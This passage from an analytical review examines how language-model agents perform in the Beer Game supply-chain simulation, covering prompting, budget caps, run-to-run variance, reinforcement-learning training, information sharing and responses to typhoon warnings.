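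Long and colleagues attribute the differences to reasoning ability. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a companion article for managers, reports that newer models often used an order-up-to rule, while older ones often failed to give a coherent reason for their orders. This explanation fits most of the table. But the winner, Qwen-3 4B, is a small model with about 4 billion parameters, and it cost a third as much as GPT-5 mini. General ability doesn't seem to predict performance very well once a model can follow the rules.

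The headline result has also changed because of Qwen. In the companion article, the largest saving against the students is 67%, achieved by Llama 4 Maverick with a budget cap and shared demand data. In the later paper it is 80%, achieved by Qwen with the same help. Qwen's costs were already 77% below the student average without that help, so the cap and the shared data contributed very little to the record.

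The budget cap lowered costs for the other models, by a quarter for GPT-5 mini and by about 40% for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. It stops a player who runs out of beer from placing a huge order, so that order never reaches the stage above.

Rewording the goal had stranger effects. Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with "minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". The two goals are equivalent, because a team's total cost is already a weighted sum of its backlog and stock, yet the new wording cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 44%. Long and colleagues also report a 33% cut for GPT-4.1 mini, but their table lists the same starting cost for both models, which may be a copying error.

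The new wording raised costs by 22% with GPT-5 mini and 70% with Qwen, and lowered them by 15% with Llama 4 Maverick. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the effect on more advanced models is negligible. A manager who rewrites a working prompt should probably test the new version.

### Why more data hurt the stronger models

To share information, Long and colleagues added an "orchestrator", a coordinator that sees the whole chain and passes selected facts to the players but makes no decisions. When it told every player what customers had bought that week, average costs fell for all the models, by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. (GPT-5 mini's costs vary so much between runs that its 18% could be chance, and once the model had a budget cap, adding the demand figure saved only another $12.)

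The orchestrator then added a five-week history of demand and an analysis of its volatility. GPT-4o mini's cost fell further, to $2,171, which was 69% below its cost with no help. The more advanced models did worse than they had with the current figure alone. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra data distracted these models, but did not test this explanation.

The demand pattern suggests a more specific explanation. Customers switch from 4 cases to 8 in week 5 and stay there, so from then on the latest figure is a perfect forecast. In week 7, a five-week history shows 4, 4, 8, 8 and 8, with an average of 6.4 and considerable volatility. A player who relies on this history will forecast too little demand and may also add safety stock against variation that has already ended. A weak model that was ordering wildly could still gain from basing its orders on any sensible average. If this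 explanation is right, the history would be more useful in a game with random demand, where the latest figure is a poor forecast.

Long and colleagues also gave players data on their stock position and supply line. This helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, which is surprising because neglect of the supply line is the best-known mistake in the game. Croson and Donohue's players could see every stage's stock but still didn't count beer on order. The supply line may still be important, but these results mean that a player needs a rule for using the data as well as the data itself.

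### Two savings from one budget cap

Long and colleagues report that the budget cap lowered costs for Qwen-3 4B by 3% in the 20-week game (from $728 to $708) and by 22% in the 25-week game (from $1,585 to about $1,240).

The five extra weeks more than doubled the uncapped team's cost. Comparing the two sets of games suggests that weeks 21 to 25 cost about $860 without the cap and $530 with it, so nearly all of the saving came in those weeks.

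The way the cap works makes this plausible. In the 25-week game, it limited each player's total spending to twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so if one unit of budget buys one case, each player could order up to 368. A player who orders 8 a week uses only 200 and stays under the limit, but one whose orders grow erratic late in the game reaches it.

The table of 20-week results labels the model Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model than Qwen-3 4B. This is probably a mistake, because the savings over GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick that Long and colleagues attribute to Qwen-3 4B match that row exactly. If the label is right, the 3% and the 22% belong to different models and the comparison means much less.

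Setting the cap also requires knowing total demand before the game begins. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose cap gives little protection and that a tight one can stop a player from responding to a real rise in demand.

### The same game, thirty times

Unlike a formula, a language model usually doesn't give the same order every time it receives the same numbers, because it draws each word of its reply at random from a set of likely ones. Over 30 identical 20-week games, GPT-5 mini's cost had a standard deviation of $906, or 42% of its average. The standard deviation was 46% of the average for Llama 4 Maverick and 13% for GPT-4o mini.

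GPT-4o mini had the lowest percentage, but its standard deviation of $891 was almost the same as GPT-5 mini's. Its percentage was lower only because its average cost was so high.

For each stage and week, Long and colleagues calculate the variance of the order across repeated runs with the same customer demand. They use the term "agent bullwhip" for cases where this variance is larger at one stage than at the stage below it, or where it grows from one week to the next at the same stage.

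This differs from the ordinary variance ratio, which compares orders over the weeks of a single game. If a factory orders 4 cases every week in one run and 12 every week in another, its orders have no variance within either run, but each week's order has a variance of 16 across the two runs. A firm could be pleased with either run and still be unable to predict which one it would get.

In 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, even in week 15. The wholesaler's orders differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The spread also grew during the game. A slightly larger order in week 3 changes the stock and backlog figures in every later prompt, so the model soon receives different inputs in two runs that began identically.

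### Demand or decisions

In ordinary use, customer demand would vary too. To separate its effect from that of the model's own randomness, Long and colleagues use the law of total variance:

variance of an order = variance of its average across demand paths + average of its variance within each path

A demand path is one complete sequence of customer purchases. The first term is the demand-driven part, and the second is the decision-driven part, which Long and colleagues call the decision bullwhip.

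Suppose customer demand is equally likely to follow either of two paths. In week 15 the factory orders 6 cases on average under one path and 10 under the other. Under each path, its order varies between runs with a variance of 9. Each average is 2 cases from their midpoint of 8, so the demand-driven part of the variance is 2², or 4. The decision-driven part is 9, for a total of 13. Better forecasts of customer demand could reduce only the demand-driven part.

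A simplified chain shows how the decision-driven part can grow. Every stage follows an order-up-to rule, but its target varies slightly at random each week. If the target is one case too high this week, the stage orders one extra case, then one fewer next week when the target returns to normal. Random variation in the target with variance σ² therefore adds 2σ² to the variance of that stage's orders.

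The next stage up can't tell these changes from real demand. It passes them on and also adjusts its own forecast and target. If m is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers and θ is, as before, the weight of the newest order in the forecast, each stage multiplies the variance it receives by an average factor of

1 + 2mθ + 2m²θ² / (2 − θ)

With m = 5 and a cautious θ of 0.1, the factor is 2.26. If each stage's target has a variance of 1, the variance of orders is 2 at the retailer and at least 6.5 at the wholesaler, 17 at the distributor and 40 at the factory. The factory's orders then have a standard deviation of more than 6 cases, compared with 1 case for each stage's target. The factor would be 8.6 with a θ of 0.36, the average among Sterman's players.

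Real language models don't follow this rule with simple random errors, and the simplified chain allows negative orders. The simplified chain still shows that small inconsistencies can grow into large ones even when every player uses a reasonable rule.

### Constant demand and majority votes

Long and colleagues next ran the game with customer demand fixed at 4 cases a week. Orders still differed between runs, modestly at the retailer and much more upstream, and the differences grew over time.

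By their own definition, this adds less than it may seem to, because the earlier runs all used the same step from 4 to 8 cases, so demand could not explain the differences between those runs either. The new finding is that the chain can become erratic without a shock. The same was true of Croson and colleagues' students, though they knew that demand would never change, and the standard prompt for the models apparently does not include that information.

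A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model many times and take the most frequent reply. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 replies for every order, then with 100. The extreme orders and the large differences between runs remained.

They conclude that the instability comes from a poor ordering policy and not from incidental randomness. That can't be quite right, because even a terrible policy gives identical results every time if nothing is random. The instability requires some randomness to make two runs diverge and a policy that, along with the delays, magnifies the difference, and their simplified chain has both.

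Majority voting is also a weak way to remove randomness when a model gives two answers about equally often. Suppose 40% of its replies are "10 cases", 38% are "16 cases" and the rest are scattered. If each vote uses 100 replies, 10 wins only about 60% of the votes, and 16 wins nearly all the others. The average or median of the replies would vary less. Long and colleagues report results only for voting, so they don't rule out that another way of combining replies would work. Even then, the player's orders would be more consistent but its policy would still be poor.

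### Training one model for all four stages

Qwen's developers publish its internal numbers, so Long and colleagues could change the policy itself through further training. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts with one another:

1. The current model plays a group of simulated games, filling all four positions in each.
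2. Each order receives a score based on the costs that follow it.
3. The algorithm compares the score with those for the same stage and week in the other games of the group.
4. It makes better-than-average orders more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

If a wholesaler's costs from week 10 onwards are $100, $120, $140 and $160 in four games, the method makes its week-10 orders from the two cheaper games more likely. The method doesn't need a separate network to estimate future costs, which would be hard to learn when each player sees only its own stage and an order's costs appear weeks later.

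Customer demand in training was random around a mean that changed from game to game, usually well above the 4 or 8 cases of the standard game. Long and colleagues then tested the model on the standard pattern over 25 weeks:

| | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Highest of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
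| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with budget cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Training cut the average cost by 40%, and the worst game after training cost less than the average game before it. No player ordered 100 cases or more in any week, even without a budget cap. In Long and colleagues' charts, most of the variation in orders between runs disappeared after training.

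The cap makes results as predictable as training does and requires no access to the model's internals, but the trained model plays at lower cost. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

These costs are less impressive when compared with those of a simple rule. Under the classroom rules, a team whose players order exactly what was last ordered from them pays $528 over 25 weeks in every run. The comparison is rough because the delays in the GenAI Beer Game may differ slightly from the classroom's, but the trained model probably still has higher costs than copying the last order. If the model has an advantage, it would have to appear in games where copying fails, such as those that begin with large backlogs.

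### Training each stage separately

Independent companies might prefer to train their own players, so Long and colleagues trained four separate copies of Qwen, one for each stage, and scored each on its own stage's costs. The trained team did worse than the untrained one. Orders still varied widely between runs, with extreme values late in the game.

Long and colleagues tried scoring orders by the team's cost and by the stage's own cost, counted either over the whole game or only from the week of the order onwards. Scoring by the stage's own costs from that week onwards worked best and produced the $952. This version didn't reward players for saving their partners money either, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that training works only when players learn from the costs of the whole chain.

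The successful version used a single model that learned from all four positions. This might matter partly because a shared model gets four times as much experience from each game as a separate one does. It also practises with partners that use the same policy, so the retailer and wholesaler become steadier together. Separate models may each adapt to the others' current mistakes, then face different mistakes after the next update.

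Long and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities. Training the separate models on four times as many games would test whether they lacked experience, and training them on team costs would test whether the scoring was the cause.

The distinction affects what companies would have to share. If team costs were essential, someone would need to add up every firm's costs. If pooled experience is what matters, the firms instead need to contribute records of their stock, orders and costs to one model and then all use it. That is no easier to arrange between a brewer and a supermarket, but a company that owns several stages of the supply chain could do it.

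Agents that are each trained to benefit their own stage can fail even when they share information in training, as Jiang and colleagues' reinforcement learners did. But those learners could profit from a partner's excessive orders. In Long and colleagues' version, excess stock and backlog cost every stage money, so a player that keeps its own costs low does its partners much less harm.

### Guiding a model through the problem

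Another approach leaves the model unchanged and improves its instructions. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning* (2025), Boussioux, Chen and colleagues had people question a model in a structured dialogue and refine its reasoning over several rounds. They aimed to find a type of prompt that helps the model reason more reliably about the game.

They compared this method with three others in 36-week games: plain GPT-4o, GPT-4o with relevant documents added to its prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), and GPT-4o told to reason step by step (chain of thought). Guided reasoning lowered total costs, made orders less variable, and led to more consistent decisions than plain GPT-4o. The distributor and the manufacturer gained most. Swings are usually largest at those stages, so they also had the most room to improve.

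Boussioux and colleagues say the retrieved documents helped less because the model had trouble using them. This fits Long and colleagues' finding that supply-line data did little to help their players. A text about the bullwhip effect doesn't specify how many cases a wholesaler with 2 in stock and 30 on order should buy.

The people asking the questions deserve some of the credit for the result. Someone who understands the game can steer a model towards counting beer on order, and the finished prompt then contains some of that person's knowledge. This doesn't matter if a company only wants a good player, but it means the result shows what GPT-4o can do with expert help, not what it would work out alone. GPT-4o is also an older model, from the generation that gained most when Long and colleagues reworded the goal.

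### Newer models

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier and are far behind today's best. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four newer ones: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Four copies of one model ran a supply chain with the usual game's delays, costs and opening stock, over 40 days instead of weeks. An importer replaced the distributor, with a port between the importer and an overseas factory.

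This set-up gave the models more help than Long and colleagues'. Customers bought between 0 and 8 units a day, with each number equally likely, and the prompt included this information. It also showed each player its supply line and full record of past days, and set the lowest cost for the whole chain as the goal. The prompt did not mention the Beer Game, which makes it harder for a model to rely on remembered advice.

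The table compares the models with an order-up-to rule and with Sterman's rule, set to the average parameter values for human players. All were run on the same ten demand paths with the port open. The last column shows the weight given to a unit on order relative to a unit in stock. This weight varied between stages.

| | Cost over 40 days | Compared with order-up-to rule | Weight on supply line |
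|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | – | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +4% | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +16% | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +44% | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +77% | 27% or less |
| Sterman's rule, human averages | 1,284 | +116% | 34% |

All four models beat the imitation of human players, and Terra came close to a rule whose targets Joo and colleagues had tuned for this chain. None of the models produced a bullwhip effect in normal weather, as the average variance of their orders was below that of customer demand at every stage. Orders under the order-up-to rule had a slightly higher variance than demand, and in the chain run by Sterman's rule the variance of factory orders was 3.8 times that of demand.

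Opus and Sonnet had higher costs in the game mainly because they held more stock. All four models would have looked excellent if measured only by the variance of their orders.

Sonnet's orders were steady, even though it gave beer on order no more weight than people do. At the retailer and the factory, it even ordered slightly more when more beer was on its way. But it corrected less than a tenth of any stock shortfall per day. Under Sterman's rule, that is slow enough for orders to settle even if a player ignores the supply line completely, so Sonnet's neglect of the supply line had no visible effect on its orders as long as nothing unusual happened.

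Joo and colleagues then warned all four companies on day 11 that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15 the chance changed to 70% or 30%. The port closed for three days from day 17 in half of the cases, weighted by probability.

After a warning of a shortage, a chain using an order-up-to rule did best when only the importer stocked up, and by half of the expected shortage. This saved about 6 per run over 1,000 demand paths. When all four stages stocked up by the full expected shortage, the warning raised the cost by 63, because the retailer and the wholesaler pulled goods away from the importer just before its supply stopped.

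The language models made a version of this mistake. Costs were higher with the warning than without it, by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet. With ten demand paths, only the increases for Opus and Sonnet are clearly more than chance. In every chain except Terra's, retailers and wholesalers ordered noticeably more, though the port supplied neither of them directly. One Sonnet retailer wrote that a possible closure justified "ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer".

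That advice is sensible for a shop on its own. When the forecast pointed to a closure and the port did close, the Sonnet wholesaler's extra orders emptied the importer's warehouse, and the importer's backlog rose from 64 to 191 unit-days. The Sonnet importer also kept ordering more while the port was shut, even though nothing could arrive until it reopened.

These runs can't show whether newer models are more consistent. Joo and colleagues sampled each decision only once, so differences in the models' answers can't be separated from differences in customer demand. Small 2026 models are still erratic, at least in a related game. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) replayed identical games with GPT-6 Luna, and the variance ratio of an upstream stage could change by a factor of 17. Testing whether the strongest models have the same problem will require repeated runs with the same sequence of customer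 demand, as Long and colleagues did with Qwen.

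## Language models that share information or negotiate

The language models in Long and colleagues' experiments could not message each other, and a coordinator could pass them only facts, such as what customers had bought. Other researchers have let agents exchange more, including their likely reactions, proposals for a joint plan, stock levels and forecasts. Extra information helps only if it leads agents to place better orders, and the human experiments give some reason to doubt that it always will. Croson and Donohue's students could see every stage's stock and still ignored the beer they had on order.

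### Telling partners how an order would change

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) has agents send a "sensitivity" with each order, a short statement of how the order would change if conditions changed. This gives a wholesaler some information about what a retailer will order next, whereas a note such as "inventory low" only explains the current order. In one of the paper's examples, an agent orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if capacity upstream improved.

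Such a statement reveals part of the sender's ordering rule, so it is directly relevant to coordination risk. Suppose the sender's customers are also buying about 120 units. A 10% rise in demand is then 12 units, and the sender would order 15 more. A supplier that later receives an order for 135 can infer that customers probably want 12 more and that the other 3 are for stock. Without the statement, it might have planned for 15 more every week.

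The protocol then combines the sensitivities from an agent's neighbours into a few variables, such as a target stock, that guide the agent's next decision. One round for a wholesaler might go as follows (the retailer's figures come from the example above and the rest are made up):

1. The retailer orders 120 units and reports that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%.
2. The distributor reports that it would order 25 more in the same case.
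3. The protocol averages the two answers, which gives 20, and adds half of that to the wholesaler's target stock, raising it from 200 to 210.
4. In the next round, the wholesaler's model reads the new target and decides how much to order.

The protocol can also use statements in ordinary language, with a language model reading what the neighbours have written and proposing the new values. This should handle conditional statements better than the arithmetic version above, which raises the target whether or not demand has actually gone up. A language model can take account of a remark such as "current spike seems temporary".

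### What the protocol saved, and compared with what

Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol with copies of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from early 2024. The game lasted 20 rounds, and customer demand doubled in round 4. The baseline agents also exchanged messages, but these contained only their orders and the reasons for them. Their average cost was $7,300. With the protocol, the average was $4,251, or 42% less, and the chain settled within three or four rounds of the jump in demand instead of ten or more.

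The arithmetic version cost $4,680, still 36% below the baseline. Most of the saving therefore doesn't depend on a language model interpreting its neighbours' remarks.

Each figure is an average of only three to five runs. If Haiku's costs varied between identical games as much as GPT-5 mini's did, even a $3,000 difference could be due to chance. Haiku's costs may have varied less, though, because Chopra and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's replies less random. The $429 difference between the written and arithmetic versions is too small to rely on.

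They didn't compare the protocol with an order-up-to rule or any other fixed formula. They also don't state the costs per unit, the opening stock or the level of demand. If they used the standard values, a team whose players copied the last order they received would have paid $408 over the 20 rounds, about a tenth of what the agents paid with the protocol. The protocol would then have reduced the costs of a team that still performed badly. Long and colleagues' coordinator cut GPT-4o mini's costs by a similar share just by announcing the latest customer demand.

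It is also unclear whether the sharing produced the saving. The protocol gave each agent a target stock, which the baseline agents lacked. An order-up-to rule mainly needs a target, so a model that orders wildly might improve with any sensible target, even one it set privately. Chopra and colleagues write that the two versions differ only in the sharing of sensitivities, but a test with private targets would be needed to confirm that sharing made the difference.

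The protocol assumes that agents answer honestly. In the Beer Game they have no reason to lie, because the whole team wants the lowest cost. But Lee and colleagues' analysis of rationing shows that shops competing for scarce goods have a reason to exaggerate their orders, and they could exaggerate their sensitivities just as easily. Chopra and colleagues also tried the protocol in Fishbanks, a simulation in which companies compete for the same fish. With 12 agents, the researchers' measure of sustainability rose by 25%, but overfishing continued, and the fish stock stayed above its critical level for only two seasons longer than in the baseline.

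### Agreeing on the order itself

A sensitivity helps a supplier interpret an order, but the buyer still decides alone how much to order. In *Agentic LLMs in the supply chain*, Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2025) instead have agents negotiate towards a consensus, with the goal of minimizing the whole chain's total cost. According to Joo and colleagues, who adopted the same goal for their typhoon experiment, the result shows that agents can reduce the bullwhip effect by negotiating with each other.

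For example, if customers buy 8 cases a week and a retailer has 8 cases fewer in stock than it wants, the retailer on its own would order 16 cases this week and 8 the next. A wholesaler that is low on beer could propose two orders of 12 instead. The retailer would buy the same amount in total, but the wholesaler would receive two equal orders and have nothing to misread as a jump in demand. The retailer would get 4 cases a week later than it wanted, which would cost the team at most $4 in backlog at the retailer. The deal is worthwhile if a sudden order for 16 would have cost the stages upstream more than that.

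Whether the retailer agrees to wait depends on its goal. A retailer minimizing only its own stage's costs would refuse unless the wholesaler offered something in return, and two agents might make a deal that raises costs for the other stages. Even when all the agents share a goal, an agreement to keep orders steady can be expensive if sales slump for a long time.

Language models have one advantage over the human teams that were allowed to talk. Wu and Katok's players had to agree on a plan before the game and then follow it without talking. Language models can negotiate again every week, so they only need to agree on what to do next.

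### One strong reasoner in a weak team

Agents that belong to different companies are unlikely to be equally capable. To find out how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in the same chain. They used DeepSeek-V3 and the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1 and the stronger GPT-5. The stronger models are better at reasoning step by step, though all four had instructions to reason before answering.

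In each model family, Jiang and colleagues ran a team of four weaker models, a team of four stronger ones, and four mixed teams, each with one stronger model in a different position. Customers bought between 0 and 8 cases a week, and each team played 32 games of 20 weeks.

Orders grew significantly more variable upstream in every team, including those made up only of stronger models. Replacing one weaker model with a stronger one helped only at the retailer, and only moderately. As the wholesaler, distributor or factory, the stronger model lowered its own stage's costs but made orders more variable, and the team's total cost was higher than that of four weaker models.

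A likely reason is that only the retailer sees what customers buy. A stronger model upstream has to work from orders that other agents have already distorted. Paine's simulations also found that improving the retailer's ordering rule saved the most and improving the factory's saved the least. The deep Q-network was instead most useful at the factory, but it had learned from the whole team's costs and could make up for its partners' mistakes.

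Jiang and colleagues show the mixed teams' costs only in charts, without a statistical test. A few extreme games raised the experiment's averages. For the team of four DeepSeek-R1 models, the mean variance of orders was 29 and the median was 12. The claim that a better player can harm its team therefore needs more evidence than the claim that better players don't eliminate the bullwhip effect.

### Short-sighted, and told to be selfish

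Jiang and colleagues give two explanations for these results. The first is short-sightedness, by which they mean underweighting the supply line. They fitted a version of Sterman's rule to each agent's orders and compared the weight on goods on order with the weight on stock. In all 24 combinations of team and information, significantly more agents underweighted the supply line than did not (p < 0.001).

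This shows that underweighting the supply line is common but not how strong it is, because Jiang and colleagues report only whether the weight was lower, not by how much. Their test doesn't distinguish an agent that counts 90% of its supply line from one that counts none of it. The difference matters because GPT-6.1 Terra underweighted its supply line somewhat in Joo and colleagues' experiment and still came close to the cost of an order-up-to rule.

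The second explanation is self-interest. A stronger model upstream reduced its own costs while the team's costs rose, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as agents putting themselves first. But each agent was told to minimize its own costs, whereas players in the human experiments shared a team score, so an agent that saved money at its partners' expense was following its instructions. The result is still a useful warning to companies that would each deploy an agent to cut their own costs, but it doesn't show how the models would act with a common goal.

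### Every stage's stock in the prompt

All the teams also played with the stock and backlog of every stage in each agent's prompt, as Croson and Donohue's students had done with a bar chart. These are the results for the teams of identical models:

| | Average cost, own stock only | Average cost, all stock | Median variance of orders, own stock only | Median variance of orders, all stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
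| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

Shared data cut costs by 9% to 27% and the median variance by 10% to 41%. All four reductions in variance were statistically significant. In the recent repeats with students, the median variance fell by 14% and 36%, so the models seem to have benefited about as much as people do.

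For DeepSeek, replacing all four agents with stronger ones cut costs by 35%, while sharing the data cut them by 22%. For GPT, neither change did much alone, but together they cut costs by 36%. GPT-5 used the data much better than GPT-4.1, which suggests that an agent has to be fairly capable to benefit from seeing the whole chain.

However, the prompts that shared information also gave the agents a common goal, which they had otherwise lacked. Agents that could see only their own stock had to decide based on their local situation. When they could see everything, the prompt added, "Please use this shared information to make globally optimal decisions." The new goal, rather than the data, could explain some or all of the improvement, as well as Jiang and colleagues' finding that shared information makes selfish behavior disappear. Two more conditions would separate the effects, one with the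 data but not the new goal and one with the goal but not the data.

Other attempts to repeat the human experiment with language models have had less success. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that in nearly all positions, Llama and Qwen agents failed to use shared stock data to steady their orders. With the shared data, DeepSeek agents ordered significantly more steadily in one position (p = 0.008) but not in the other three (p between 0.30 and 0.80). Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier test with GPT-4 that found no significant effect (p = 0.573).

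An agent's attitude to risk may also matter. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), shared information reduced the bullwhip effect among risk-neutral or cautious agents, but the benefit could shrink or even reverse among risk-seeking ones. A cautious agent that sees plenty of beer at the next stage can stop ordering extra, while a risk-seeking agent may treat the same stock as an opportunity.

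Jiang and colleagues' only fixed-formula baseline was a relative of the order-up-to rule. They report that it neither amplified orders significantly nor neglected the supply line, but they don't report its costs. They nevertheless describe the strongest models as converging on a near-optimal strategy. Their evidence is that the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 teams did not differ significantly in the variance of their orders, but two teams can perform equally well without either being near the optimum.

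Joo and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison because it used the same customer demand, delays, costs and opening stock. Their order-up-to chain cost 594 over 40 days, an average of about 300 per 20 days. The first 20 days would cost somewhat more than the last 20 because the chain starts with more stock than it needs. Even so, the best language-model teams, at 407 and 412, probably had higher costs than players who follow a well-chosen rule and see only their own stage.

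### Sharing between two neighbours

Because it is harder to get four companies to share information than two, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, let only two neighbouring stages share it: the retailer and wholesaler, the wholesaler and distributor, or the distributor and factory. They compared these pairs with full sharing and no sharing, using teams of DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5 32B or Llama 3.1 8B. Each set-up again had 32 runs of 20 weeks.

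They conclude that sharing information between two stages can benefit the chain about as much as sharing it among all four. If that is right, any two neighbouring companies could start without waiting for the rest. The result would be surprising, because distributors and factories gained the most from seeing the stock below them in the human experiments, so sharing between only the retailer and wholesaler should not solve most of the problem.

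The evidence is thin. The paper is a three-page abstract that doesn't report costs, the size of the reduction in variance, or a comparison with an order-up-to rule. Similar results for partial and full sharing don't prove that the two are equal, especially when results vary greatly from game to game. The findings also conflict with *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, which reports that the same model families, Llama and Qwen, mostly failed to use shared stock data. Differences in prompts or model versions may explain why.

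DeepSeek's orders varied significantly less than those of Qwen and Llama, whatever the agents shared, and Qwen's varied less than Llama's. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the two sharing agents in a Llama team with DeepSeek or Qwen, the variance of the team's orders fell to about that of an all-Qwen team. A single stronger model placed upstream did not do as well in the earlier mixed teams, where agents saw only their own stock. Comparing the two experiments can't show whether the improvement came from having two stronger models or from letting them see each other's stock.

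*Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is another abstract by the group from the same conference. Its table of order variances is identical to the one in the longer paper on stronger and weaker reasoners, so it describes the same games and doesn't independently confirm their results. It doesn't cover partial sharing.

### One warning for the whole chain

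Unlike data on current stock, a forecast may turn out to be wrong, and everyone who receives it may act on it at the same time. Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment tests both problems, because all four companies received the same warnings that the importer's port might close. The stated probabilities were accurate, so when the warnings gave a 70% chance of closure, the port closed 70% of the time.

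The information had some value, even though it raised costs in the chains run by language models. A three-day closure stops 12 units from reaching the importer, so a 50% chance of closure means an expected shortage of 6 units, and a 70% chance means 8.4. Joo and colleagues added different multiples of this shortage to the targets of an order-up-to chain and measured how the warning then changed its average cost over 1,000 demand paths:

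| Extra stock, as a multiple of the expected shortage | Only the importer stocks up | All four stages stock up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | saves 5 | costs 2 |
| 1 | costs 1 | costs 63 |
| 4 | costs 111 | costs 788 |

Without a warning, the typhoon would be expected to cost this chain 58. Even the best response, in which the importer alone added half of the expected shortage, saved only about a tenth of that.

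Extra stock adds costs even when the port closes. When the forecast pointed to a closure, the importer added the full amount, and the port then closed, the importer and the stages below it saved 42 in backlog costs. But they paid 16 more for storage, and the factory's costs rose by 13, mostly because it couldn't fill the extra orders at once. The net saving was about 12. If the port stayed open after the same forecast, the extra stock cost 18.

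### How the agents used the warning

An order takes four days to reach the importer, so after the first warning on day 11, only orders placed that day or the next could arrive before the port closed on day 17. The second forecast, on day 15, was useful mainly for deciding whether to stop ordering extra.

The table compares the four language models on the same ten demand paths. The first three columns cover games in which the second forecast pointed to a closure and the port then closed. The last two cover all outcomes, weighted by probability.

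| | Extra units ordered, days 11–15 | Share of those ordered on days 11–12 | Extra units ordered, days 16–19 | Average cost of the warning | Share of that cost from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 51% | −4.7 | 17 | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 45% | −5.3 | 26 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 38% | −12.0 | 62 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 27% | +30.8 | 169 | 44% |

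If the importer in an order-up-to chain covers the full expected shortage, the chain orders 14 extra units between days 11 and 15. Terra ordered about that many extra units, while the other three ordered roughly two to three times as many. For Terra and Sol, most of the loss came from false alarms, when the chain had paid to store goods it didn't need, although with only ten demand paths, their losses could be due to chance. Opus and Sonnet lost more than half of their money in games where the port closed.

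The amount of extra stock can't explain Sonnet's result. Opus ordered more but lost only about a third as much, and an order-up-to chain that ordered as much extra as Sonnet would have lost between 23 and 37, not 169. Sonnet's timing was worse. It placed only about a quarter of its extra orders on the first two days, then ordered another 31 units around the time of the closure, when the other models cut back. Sonnet also gave the least weight to goods on order. This fits its behavior, because an agent that looks mainly at its stock on hand will keep ordering while earlier shipments wait outside the port. With only four models, the link between this weighting and the loss is only suggestive.

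The agents were also slow to adjust their orders when the news improved. When the second forecast lowered the chance of a closure to 30%, the order-up-to chain ordered about 2 units less than normal that day to use up some of its extra stock. Terra's orders returned to normal, while the others kept ordering more than normal (5.4 units more in Sonnet's case). In the 12 days after the authorities announced that the port would stay open, the language-model chains held 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the order-up-to chain.

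Joo and colleagues used only one prompt wording and set the models to reason briefly. Longer reasoning might have helped with the timing, which requires only counting days.

More thought may not settle who should stock up, because every agent knew where the port was but none could find out what the others planned. Terra's agents came closest to a sensible division of labor. While the warnings were in force, its importer mentioned the typhoon or the port in 97% of its reasons, and its other stages did so about half the time. Opus's and Sonnet's agents did so in every reason at every stage. The importer might have prevented some of the loss by telling its customers that it would cover the closure and that they should order as usual, but the agents in this experiment had no way to send such a message.

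A company could also send the warning to the importer alone. A more accurate forecast would not have the same effect. Joo and colleagues repeated the order-up-to tests with a second forecast that was right 90% of the time, and the chain still lost money when all four stages covered the full expected shortage.

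## What a score in the game measures

A player can order very steadily and still run up high costs, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the typhoon experiment. Whether a player looks good can depend on the measure, the number of games played, and the version of the game the experimenter chooses.

### Cost, steadiness and consistency

Researchers mostly score players by total cost, by the variance ratio and, for language models, by the spread between repeated runs. A player can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. If a retailer with 12 cases in stock orders 4 a week while customers buy 8, its orders have no variance and are the same in every run, but after 20 weeks it owes customers 68 cases and has paid $618.

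Variable orders can also be sensible, as when some of Wu and Katok's teams began by using up surplus stock. *Metrics for bullwhip effect analysis* (2013) judges a chain on both its internal efficiency and its service to customers, rather than on a single number.

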